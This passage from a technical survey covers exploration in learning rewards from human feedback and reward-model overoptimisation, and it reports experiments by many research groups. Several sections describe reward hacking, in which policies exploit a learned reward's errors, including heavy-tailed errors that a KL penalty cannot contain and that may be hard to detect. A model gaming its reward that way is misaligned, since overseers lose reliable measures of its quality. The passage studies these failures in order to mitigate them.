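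A learned reward can be reused successfully to train a new policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from an imperfect reward function and corrects it with comparisons. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But on the glucose task, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the experimenters had used while repairing the reward. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps, a limit that would be unnecessary if the reward were correct.

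## Exploration when the reward is still being learned

A reward model can score a rarely visited place too high, as in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, or too low. If the score is too low, the policy avoids the place, so nobody compares the clips that would correct the error.

### What exploration has to find

An agent explores when it takes actions that don't currently look best in order to learn from them. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) distinguish undirected methods, which pick exploratory actions at random, from directed methods, which steer the policy towards states that it has rarely visited or that seem informative. An entropy bonus is undirected, while a novelty bonus, which adds reward for unfamiliar states, is directed.

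Researchers developed exploration methods to find rewards that the environment already gives, such as a treasure at the end of a maze, and to learn how the environment responds to actions. When the reward is learned from human feedback, exploration should also produce behaviour worth asking a person about. In an ordinary task, one visit to a state reveals its reward. With a learned reward, a visit yields only the reward model's current guess, which improves only if someone compares a clip of that visit, or of similar behaviour, with another clip.

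*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how badly ordinary exploration can fail when visiting a state doesn't reveal its reward. In its example, a corridor has a small coin close to the start and a large coin at the far end. An optimistic program, which assumes that anything unfamiliar is very rewarding, tries both coins and settles on the large one. But if the program can see a coin's value only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty, it takes the near coin without pushing the button and learns nothing. Both coins still look equally good, so it keeps taking the one that is a shorter walk away. It never pushes the button because doing so looks like a penalty with no benefit.

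One solution separates seeking reward from seeking information. The program counts how often it has tried each action in each state. If the lowest count is too small compared with the logarithm of the total number of steps, the program heads for that state to try that action, regardless of the reward it expects. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a related approach that plans which rewards to observe. In learning from human feedback, the training program usually chooses which clips people see, so the policy can only influence which clips are available.

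### The exploration trap

Freire and colleagues describe how a policy and its reward model can keep each other from improving. Suppose that halfway through training the policy reaches a state it has never seen. The true reward there is 1, but the reward model has no comparisons involving that state and predicts 0. A familiar state has a reward of 0.5, which the model predicts correctly.

| | Familiar state | New state |
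|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 |
| Predicted reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted reward plus a novelty bonus | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Predicted reward after comparisons | 0.5 | 1 |

Without a bonus, the policy learns to avoid the new state. People then compare fewer clips of it, and the prediction stays at 0. The opposite error tends to correct itself. If the reward model predicted 2 for a state worth 0, the policy would go there often, people would soon compare clips of it, and the prediction would fall.

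An entropy bonus does little to make the policy visit a new state when the reward model scores a familiar one higher. At the weight of 0.01 that Christiano and colleagues used, a difference of 0.5 in reward makes the familiar state $e^{50}$ times as likely as the new one in a single choice between them. A novelty bonus of 0.6 gives the new state the higher total, so the policy returns to it until people have compared it with others.

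An exploration bonus should shrink as human comparisons cover a state, not as visits or training steps accumulate. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.5 for a familiar state and 0 for a new one, and a bonus of 0.6 draws the policy to the new state. If the prediction of 0 is too low and the bonus falls to 0.4 before anyone has compared a clip of the new state, the policy returns to the familiar state and the error remains. If the new state really is worth 0, comparisons will confirm the prediction, but a permanent bonus of 0.6 would still make the policy prefer the new state.

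The size of the exploration bonus is also hard to choose, because the reward model's scale is arbitrary. If its outputs were twice as large, the familiar state would score 1, and a bonus of 0.6 would not change which state the agent prefers.

A bonus in the reward also does little to draw the policy to a state it has never reached. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such bonuses encourage a policy to revisit states, because it collects the bonus only when it reaches them. The paper instead adds a bonus directly to the estimated value of each action, which can make an action attractive before the policy has tried it.

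Another way to get the first visits is to start with a different reward. *SPEAR* (2026), a method for robot arms, describes a circular problem in which comparisons are useful only if the clips show different amounts of progress, but a policy needs a reward to make progress. SPEAR therefore starts with a rough warm-up reward from a vision-language model for approaching and touching the right object. Meanwhile, people compare clips, and the policy switches to the learned reward once its warm-up return stops improving. PEBBLE's pretraining has a similar purpose but uses no knowledge of the task.

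### Three changes tested on small tasks

Freire and colleagues suspected this problem because their implementation of the 2017 method gave very different results from run to run. On their Branching task, the policy makes ten choices between two options and gets a reward only if all ten are right. A random policy succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes, or about 49 times in 500,000 steps. The reward model needs several successes before it changes much, and by then the policy may no longer be random. The method did worse on this task than algorithms that learn from demonstrations, which can copy the right path.

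A second clue came from a grid task in which the policy sees its position along with irrelevant random numbers. In 24 runs per setting, the policy did better on average with 50 random numbers than with 5 or 500. A moderate amount of noise apparently kept the policy's behaviour varied, so the simulated teacher had more varied clips to compare. Too much noise made the true reward hard to recover.

They then tested three changes, again with 15 runs of 500,000 steps on each task:

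- **Slower policy learning.** A lower learning rate keeps the policy random for longer. This improved results on Branching only modestly.
- **Random actions in the queries.** When the system gathered clips for comparison, the policy took a random action 10% of the time. Results were similar to the original method's or much better on every task.
- **A novelty bonus.** One network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights, and its error serves as the bonus. The error is large for unfamiliar inputs and shrinks with training. This helped on Branching but did poorly on two other tasks.

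The novelty network was trained only on clips sent for comparison, so a state kept its bonus until it appeared in one of those clips, however often the policy had visited it. The bonus needs to fade in this way to avoid the trap.

The bonus did poorly on two tasks, following a curve and walking to a nearby goal on a large grid. Freire and colleagues think the policy explored too much because these tasks have so many states. The grid task has about 800,000 possible combinations of starting position and goal, more than the number of steps in a run, so there are always some that nobody has compared. They didn't tune the size of the bonus, and a smaller one might have done less harm.

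The random actions had no such drawback, probably because they affected only the clips, not the policy's reward. They also helped on a task that doesn't involve reaching new places, in which the policy sees 50 numbers and must pick the half with the larger sum. Freire and colleagues attribute this to a better balance between the two answers in the clips. But occasional random actions rarely lead far from the current policy. On a ten-step path with two options at each step, about 40% of episodes would contain at least one changed choice, but only about six in 100,000 would contain exactly five.

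### RUNE and the disagreement bonus

Liang and colleagues base their bonus on the reward model itself. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models from different random starting weights and gives the policy

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + w_t\, u(s,a), \qquad w_t = w_0(1-\rho)^t,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the three predictions, $u$ is their standard deviation and $w_t$ is the weight of the bonus at training step $t$. The models should agree where people have made many comparisons and disagree elsewhere. The bonus therefore has two ways to fade: $u$ shrinks as comparisons come in, and $w_t$ shrinks on a fixed schedule. With an initial weight of 0.05, they tried decay rates $\rho$ of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, which halve the weight about every 700, 7,000 and 70,000 steps. As in PEBBLE, they relabel all stored steps after each refit, bonus included.

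RUNE was added to PEBBLE on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, and to a PPO-based method on one of those tasks. The table shows some of the final success rates, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.8 ± 0.08 | 0.9 ± 0.14 |
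| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press (PPO) | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

Most of these spreads overlap. Four runs that always succeed and a fifth that never does would give 0.8 ± 0.4, so the improvement on Sweep Into with 10,000 comparisons may be due to a single run. If each run without the bonus had an 80% chance of success, all five would still succeed about a third of the time. The consistency across tasks is better evidence, since the average rose in 12 of the 14 combinations of task and number of comparisons, and both versions always succeeded in the other two. However, RUNE's decay rate was tuned, while plain PEBBLE has no such setting, and the simulated teacher never made mistakes.

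Liang and colleagues also compared RUNE with three bonuses that ignore the reward:

- **State entropy** is the kind of bonus that PEBBLE uses in pretraining.
- **Dynamics disagreement** pays where several models predict different next states.
- **Prediction error** pays where a single model predicts the next state badly.

All three generally made PEBBLE learn faster, and RUNE helped more on every task in the comparison. On a door-opening task, RUNE's reward models also ended up closer to the true reward than PEBBLE's. Using five or seven reward models instead of three made little difference.

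It is less clear that RUNE works by freeing policies from the trap. Suppose three reward models predict −0.6, 0 and 0.6 for the new state in the earlier example. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.6, but at RUNE's initial weight the bonus is only 0.03, so the total is still far below the familiar reward of 0.5. Since tanh keeps each prediction between −1 and 1, the bonus can never exceed about 0.06 a step. It can change the choice between options with almost equal predicted rewards, which may be common early in training, but it can't make up for a large error in the predicted reward.

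### An outside test of RUNE

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, ran RUNE again on six Meta-World tasks, with only 250 or 1,000 comparisons per task. They wanted to direct exploration towards the task and not merely towards uncertainty. Their bonus for a position of the robot's hand is

$$\frac{\text{density of that position in the compared clips}}{\text{density of that position in the policy's experience}},$$

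rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They also changed how the system chooses queries, preferring pairs of clips in which the robot clearly moves, and in different directions. The success rates after a million steps, in per cent over five runs, were:

| Task | PEBBLE | RUNE | PEBBLE with SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 82 | 54 | 92 |
| Door Unlock | 52 | 48 | 84 |
| Door Open | 60 | 60 | 80 |
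| Window Close | 60 | 80 | 98 |
| Window Open | 20 | 60 | 68 |
| Handle Press | 42 | 58 | 94 |
| Average | 53 | 60 | 86 |

RUNE was still better than PEBBLE on average, but it was much worse on Door Lock and slightly worse on Door Unlock. The bonus may not be the only reason for these differences, because the two methods also used different rules for choosing queries. Ni and colleagues plotted where the robot's hand went on Door Lock. With RUNE, the hand's positions were not particularly concentrated around the lock, while their own bonus led the hand there within 200,000 steps. Reward models disagree wherever comparisons are scarce, which is mostly in places unrelated to the lock.

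On a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task, policies trained with RUNE succeeded more often than those trained with PEBBLE at closing a door and at opening and closing a box, but less often at opening a door (40% against 50%).

SENIOR's bonus is small for a state that appears in no comparison, because such a state has a low density in the compared clips. The bonus would therefore not help with the new state in the trap. It works best when the clips already show the right part of the task and the policy needs to spend more time there.

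### Better queries from existing behaviour

One can choose more carefully among the clips the policy has already produced, instead of changing its behaviour with a bonus. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) does this with a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. If a fraction $p$ of the reward models predicts that the first clip will win, their disagreement is $p(1-p)$. This is 0 when they all agree and 0.22 when three models split two to one. The system samples random pairs for as long as time allows and sends the person the most informative pair it has found. An alternative measure is how much the person's answer is expected to reveal about the reward.

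Choosing which clips to ask people about requires no extra experience and doesn't distort the policy's reward. But it doesn't reliably help, and in the 2017 tests it made performance worse on some tasks. It also can't select clips of behavior the policy has never tried.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the disappointing results. They ran PEBBLE on a simple task, moving across a square to a goal, and recorded which clips the usual rules selected. Many came from places that the current policy no longer visited. Comparing such clips may improve the reward model overall, but it does little to improve the current policy. Selecting only recent clips worked much better. On walking tasks, performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole memory to look for high-reward behaviour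 elsewhere.

This seems to contradict Freire and colleagues, who got better results from more varied clips. But old clips in a replay memory mostly show what earlier, worse policies did, whereas random actions show what would happen if the current policy acted a little differently. The tasks also differ. A walking robot can improve gradually from what it already does, so comparisons of its recent behaviour are enough. On Branching, an agent that makes nine right choices gets no more reward than one that makes none, so recent clips may contain no hint of anything better. Recent clips don't always work better on robot arms either. In Ni and colleagues' tests, Hu and colleagues' method averaged 53%, the same as PEBBLE, and did much worse on Window Close.

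### Planning towards uncertain behaviour

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, combine a bonus with a better choice of queries. Their system also learns a model of the environment, so it can imagine the results of a sequence of actions before trying it. At each step it looks for the sequence with the highest value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\bar r_t + \lambda_r u^r_t + \lambda_d u^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\bar q_H + \lambda_q u^q_H\big),$$

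takes only the first action and plans again. Here $\bar r$ is the average predicted reward and $\bar q$ the predicted return after the last planned step. The three $u$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, about the dynamics (what happens next) and about the later return. The system adjusts the weights $\lambda$ automatically.

Because the planner scores imagined behaviour, it can aim for a state that the policy has never reached, which a bonus given on arrival can't do. The system stops exploring and switches to an ordinary learned policy once the budget of comparisons runs out, because exploring can then no longer lead to new answers that improve the reward model.

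To choose queries, it ranks pairs from the whole replay memory by a combination of high predicted reward and high uncertainty. This avoids requesting comparisons of behaviour that is uncertain but probably useless.

Nabail and colleagues tested the system on ten Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher. The scores below are success rates averaged over tasks and the whole of training, so they favour methods that learn early.

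| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 76.1 |
| Without the reward-uncertainty bonus | 75.5 |
| Without the later-return bonus | 74.3 |
| Without the dynamics bonus | 69.8 |
| Without optimistic choice of queries | 69.3 |
| Planning with none of these | 62.6 |
| RUNE | 60.8 |

Uncertainty about the reward, the quantity RUNE relies on, contributes least. Removing it lowers the average score by 0.6 points and raises the Door Open score from 70.7 to 84.5. With only five runs per version and standard errors that often exceed ten points on the harder tasks, the 0.6-point drop could easily be due to chance. The dynamics bonus and the choice of queries each contribute six to seven points, so in these tasks the policy gained more from learning how objects move and from choosing better queries than from seeking out uncertain rewards.

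The comparison with RUNE isn't quite even, because Nabail and colleagues tuned the planning horizon for each task. They also prove that if the total error in the system's value estimates grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so does its total shortfall against the best policy. The proof assumes Gaussian processes, a kind of statistical model, with accurate uncertainty estimates. The experiments used ensembles of neural networks, whose uncertainty estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

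### When disagreement and novelty mislead

The reward models in RUNE's ensemble have the same design and are trained on the same comparisons, so they may all make the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar state. If all three predict a reward of 0 for a state whose true reward is 1, the exploration bonus is zero and the agent still has no incentive to visit that state.

The reward models can also differ by a constant that doesn't matter, because comparisons don't determine each model's zero point. If one model gives two states 0.1 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, a bonus based on the raw outputs, like RUNE's, includes the arbitrary difference of 0.2. When choosing queries, Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring disagreement about which clip a person would prefer, since the offsets cancel in that prediction.

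A lack of knowledge can also be confused with noise in people's answers. Suppose three models each predict a 50% chance that people will prefer the first of two clips. The models may have learned correctly that people are split, in which case another answer would add little information. If they instead predict 10%, 50% and 90%, another answer would be valuable. Choosing the pairs whose average prediction is closest to 50% can't separate these cases, because the average is the same in both, but measuring how much the models disagree can in principle distinguish them.

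In practice, disagreement between reward models for language is a poor guide to which comparisons to learn from. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles of reward models on comparisons of summaries. Each selection method chose 4,096 comparisons for training, taking the highest-ranked of 16 random candidates each time. Neither choosing the pairs with the most disagreement nor choosing those with a predicted preference closest to 50% worked better than choosing at random.

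To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human answers with those of a reward model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. The correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, though it rose somewhat with more members and with larger models. They suspect that the members were too similar, because all of them started from the same pretrained language model and initially differed only in their final layer. The robot experiments trained every reward model from scratch, so their ensembles were probably more diverse. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models separately, which would lose some of the benefit of a single large one.

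Novelty bonuses don't need an ensemble of reward models, but they can reward a program for unfamiliar observations that teach it nothing. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, a program can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Or it can keep the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the program already knows. Viteri et al. prove that a bonus for surprising observations makes every optimal policy skip the inspection, at any discount below 1. A bonus for rarely seen observations does the same over any horizon of at least 64 steps. Both bonuses favour the display because it stays unpredictable, even though the program has nothing left to learn from it.

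A bonus for the total information gained about the environment avoids this mistake if there are finitely many possibilities and no discount. But it measures only knowledge of the environment, so a policy could learn exactly how every object in a kitchen moves without producing a clip of a table that a person would consider clean.

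## Errors in the reward model and penalties that limit them

A policy that explores well also finds the reward model's mistakes sooner. A better optimiser produces a better policy if the reward is correct, but when the reward is estimated, a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder the optimiser searches for high scores, the more overrated responses it finds.

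Overoptimisation means that training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and worse on fresh data of the same kind. An overoptimised policy can score just as highly on new prompts, and its reward model may predict held-out comparisons well. The reward model's errors are in its scores for responses that only the trained policy produces and that nobody has compared. Overoptimisation happens even with a frozen reward model, and refitting that model is one of the remedies.

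### The first systematic measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise a learned reward before true quality falls. Human judgements of every policy would have cost too much, so they replaced the labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

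They optimised against the proxy reward model with PPO and with best-of-$n$. PPO used mostly default settings and, in most runs, no KL penalty. Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any training. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $n = 1{,}000$.

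With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the KL coefficient. A larger $\alpha$ makes the curve rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it fall earlier and more steeply. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and loses its whole gain at 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

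One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that response had a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but that response had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, though, and the proxy's top response out of 30,000, about a pothole, had a higher gold score than the sponge.

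Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than guessing. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a safe divergence for one optimiser may be wrong for another.

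Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses that score $c$ above average then raises true quality by

$$c \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the variances are equal, half of each extra point of reward reflects better quality, so true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra length has stopped helping.

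### Measurements with newer models

Methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to these methods' win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Newer language models can overoptimise too. In 2025 experiments by Fu and colleagues, PPO on an unbounded learned reward drove some win rates to almost zero.

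The 2022 curves left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified case in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

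$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The divergence limits how strongly the policy can favour rare responses. The comparisons limit the gain because they involve at most $2M$ different responses, and even the best of these is only so far above average.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of its variation. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root. The experiment selected or reweighted up to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt instead of training a policy, so PPO may behave differently.

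If the formula holds, the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, from 6.9 to 13.8, so with $p$ close to 1, a project could double its divergence budget and expect about 41% more gain.

### The KL penalty and its coefficient

Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026. In PPO it usually goes into the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which each token carries its own cost and the reward model's score arrives with the last token $T$:

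$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 50% and the reference policy gives it 10%, the penalty for that token is $0.05 \times \log 5 \approx 0.08$ at $\beta = 0.05$. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference policy gets a small bonus instead, but the average penalty over the policy's own responses is never negative.

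GRPO puts the penalty in the loss rather than in the reward, which changes the effect of a given $\beta$. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, GRPO's normalisation makes their differences ten times as large but leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty then has a tenth of its nominal weight relative to the reward. A published coefficient therefore doesn't carry over from one arrangement to the other.

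The coefficient can also adapt during training. Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and updated $\beta$ after each batch:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right).$$

If the divergence is 20% or more above the target, $\beta$ rises by 2%. A target in nats doesn't depend on the reward model's arbitrary scale. If every score doubles, $\beta$ eventually doubles too.

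In a separate set of PPO runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient and found that the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the coefficient. The penalty raised the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the settings.

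If it holds generally, a team could drop the penalty and stop training when true quality peaks. The team would have to measure true quality during training, for example with new human comparisons, because the peak can't be identified from the proxy score. Fu and colleagues' better win rate with a larger $\beta$ is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping, since a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point after the same amount of training.

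Neither remedy corrects the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because the policy still maximises the wrong reward, though within a smaller region.

### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty may offer no protection if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If $U$ is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$. This average is the constant $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy, so no optimal policy exists.

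The policy can instead earn unlimited reward at almost no cost. Suppose it copies the reference policy but gives responses with a reward above $t$ a total probability of $c/t$. This adds roughly $c$ or more to the average reward, and the divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)},$$

where $\bar F(t)$ is the reference policy's probability of a reward above $t$. For $c = 10$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$:

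| Tail of the reward | $\bar F(t)$ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, $t^{-3}$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.0003 nats |
| Light, $e^{-t}$ | $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ | about 10 nats |

As $t$ grows, the KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero in the heavy-tailed case and stays near 10 nats in the light-tailed one. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy collects them rarely and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, so true quality doesn't improve.

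Light-tailed errors do little harm if they are also independent of true quality. The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ makes large errors more likely but does not change the distribution of $V$, so true quality rises as $\beta$ falls.

Kwa and colleagues admit that independence is unrealistic. In one of their examples, $V$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, and true quality never gets above about 1. They think a dependence of this kind explains the falling gold scores of 2022.

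They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible sequences, so the test can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

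One practical objection in the discussion under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post on the same result, is that training would have to sample the extreme rewards to learn such a policy, and anyone watching the scores would notice them. The post's claim that it could be impossible to detect the policy from its actions was then weakened to say that it could be difficult. The remaining worry is about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect so easily. The discussion also suggests that a reward model that keeps learning from new data may avoid the problem.

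The post proposes a different safeguard, a cap on how much more likely an action can become than it is under the reference policy. With a cap of ten, a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times can appear at most once in 100,000. Bounding the reward also prevents the failure, but it can create a new error where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, if a trading program's rewards are clipped so that a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same reward, training won't teach the program to distinguish them.

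Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $a > 1$:

$$D_a(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{a}\right].$$

Because of the power, large probability ratios add heavily to the divergence even when they are rare. Under a fixed limit on the order-2 divergence, the best policy weights each response by how far its reward exceeds a threshold. A response whose reward is 20 above the threshold gets 20 times the weight of one whose reward is 1 above it. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, it would get $e^{19}$, or about 180 million, times the weight.

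In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on scores from a small reward model, and a stronger reward model provided the gold score. Because the small model's scores looked light-tailed, they were raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, with their signs kept so that the ranking stayed the same. The gold score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with penalties of orders 2 to 10.

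The same pattern appeared with unintentional errors. In that test, the policy's token IDs were fed directly into an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which can give gibberish a very high score.

All runs used a penalty coefficient of 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi penalty was also stronger. Runs with a larger coefficient on the KL penalty would show how much of the Rényi penalty's benefit comes from its shape rather than its strength.

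### Ensembles that discount uncertain scores

A KL penalty treats every departure from the reference policy alike, whether the reward model judges the new behaviour well or badly. An ensemble can direct the penalty at doubtful scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares the average of several reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with two cautious alternatives:

$$r_{\text{lowest}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{discounted}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\text{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k).$$

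The average offers little protection, because one model that badly overrates a response can still pull it up. The lowest score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. Suppose three models score two responses:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.4, 0.9, 1.4 |
| Average ± standard deviation | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.4 |
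| Average minus variance ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.99 | 0.65 |

In the paper's best-of-$n$ experiments, the cautious scores practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes predicting a distribution of rewards for each response and converting it into one effective reward for the usual objective. One of its two conversion methods assumes the worst distribution near the predicted one, with a penalty of $\eta$ per nat of distance between them. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the effective reward is $\mu - s^2/(2\eta)$. This is the variance discount with $\lambda = 1/(2\eta)$, so the coefficient has a meaning, but someone must still choose its value.

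Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, which also matters when the policy is trained on the lowest score from several models. If one model's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', it nearly always gives the lowest score, so the policy is in effect trained on that model alone. Subtracting each model's average score on the reference policy's responses from all of its scores avoids this.

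An ensemble of reward models can't discount an error that all its members share. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles perform better when their members start from separately pretrained models than when they differ only in fine-tuning, but even then the members share some failures. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticizes ensembles for needing extra memory and computation, which they do even with more efficient forms of fine-tuning.

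### Fresh comparisons

The remaining remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current behavior, as with the Pong policy that only kept rallies going. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model goes wrong at high scores because it was trained on the initial policy's responses, few of which deserved a high score.

Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds of relabelling and training each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final gold score rises by

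$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

Under these assumptions, the highest achievable gain from $k$ rounds is $k$ times the gain from one, so four rounds would quadruple it. This is unlikely to hold for many rounds, since each would have to offer as much room for improvement as the first.

The gains did shrink in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, which tested four rounds on a policy with 410 million parameters and collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions each round. A little overoptimisation remained after the last round in every version. Fitting the reward model to all comparisons worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. That reward model also had up to four times as much data, so its advantage doesn't come only from including comparisons from earlier policies. Still, the result suggests the 2017 practice of discarding old comparisons would be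 a poor default for language models.

### When to add uncertainty and when to subtract it

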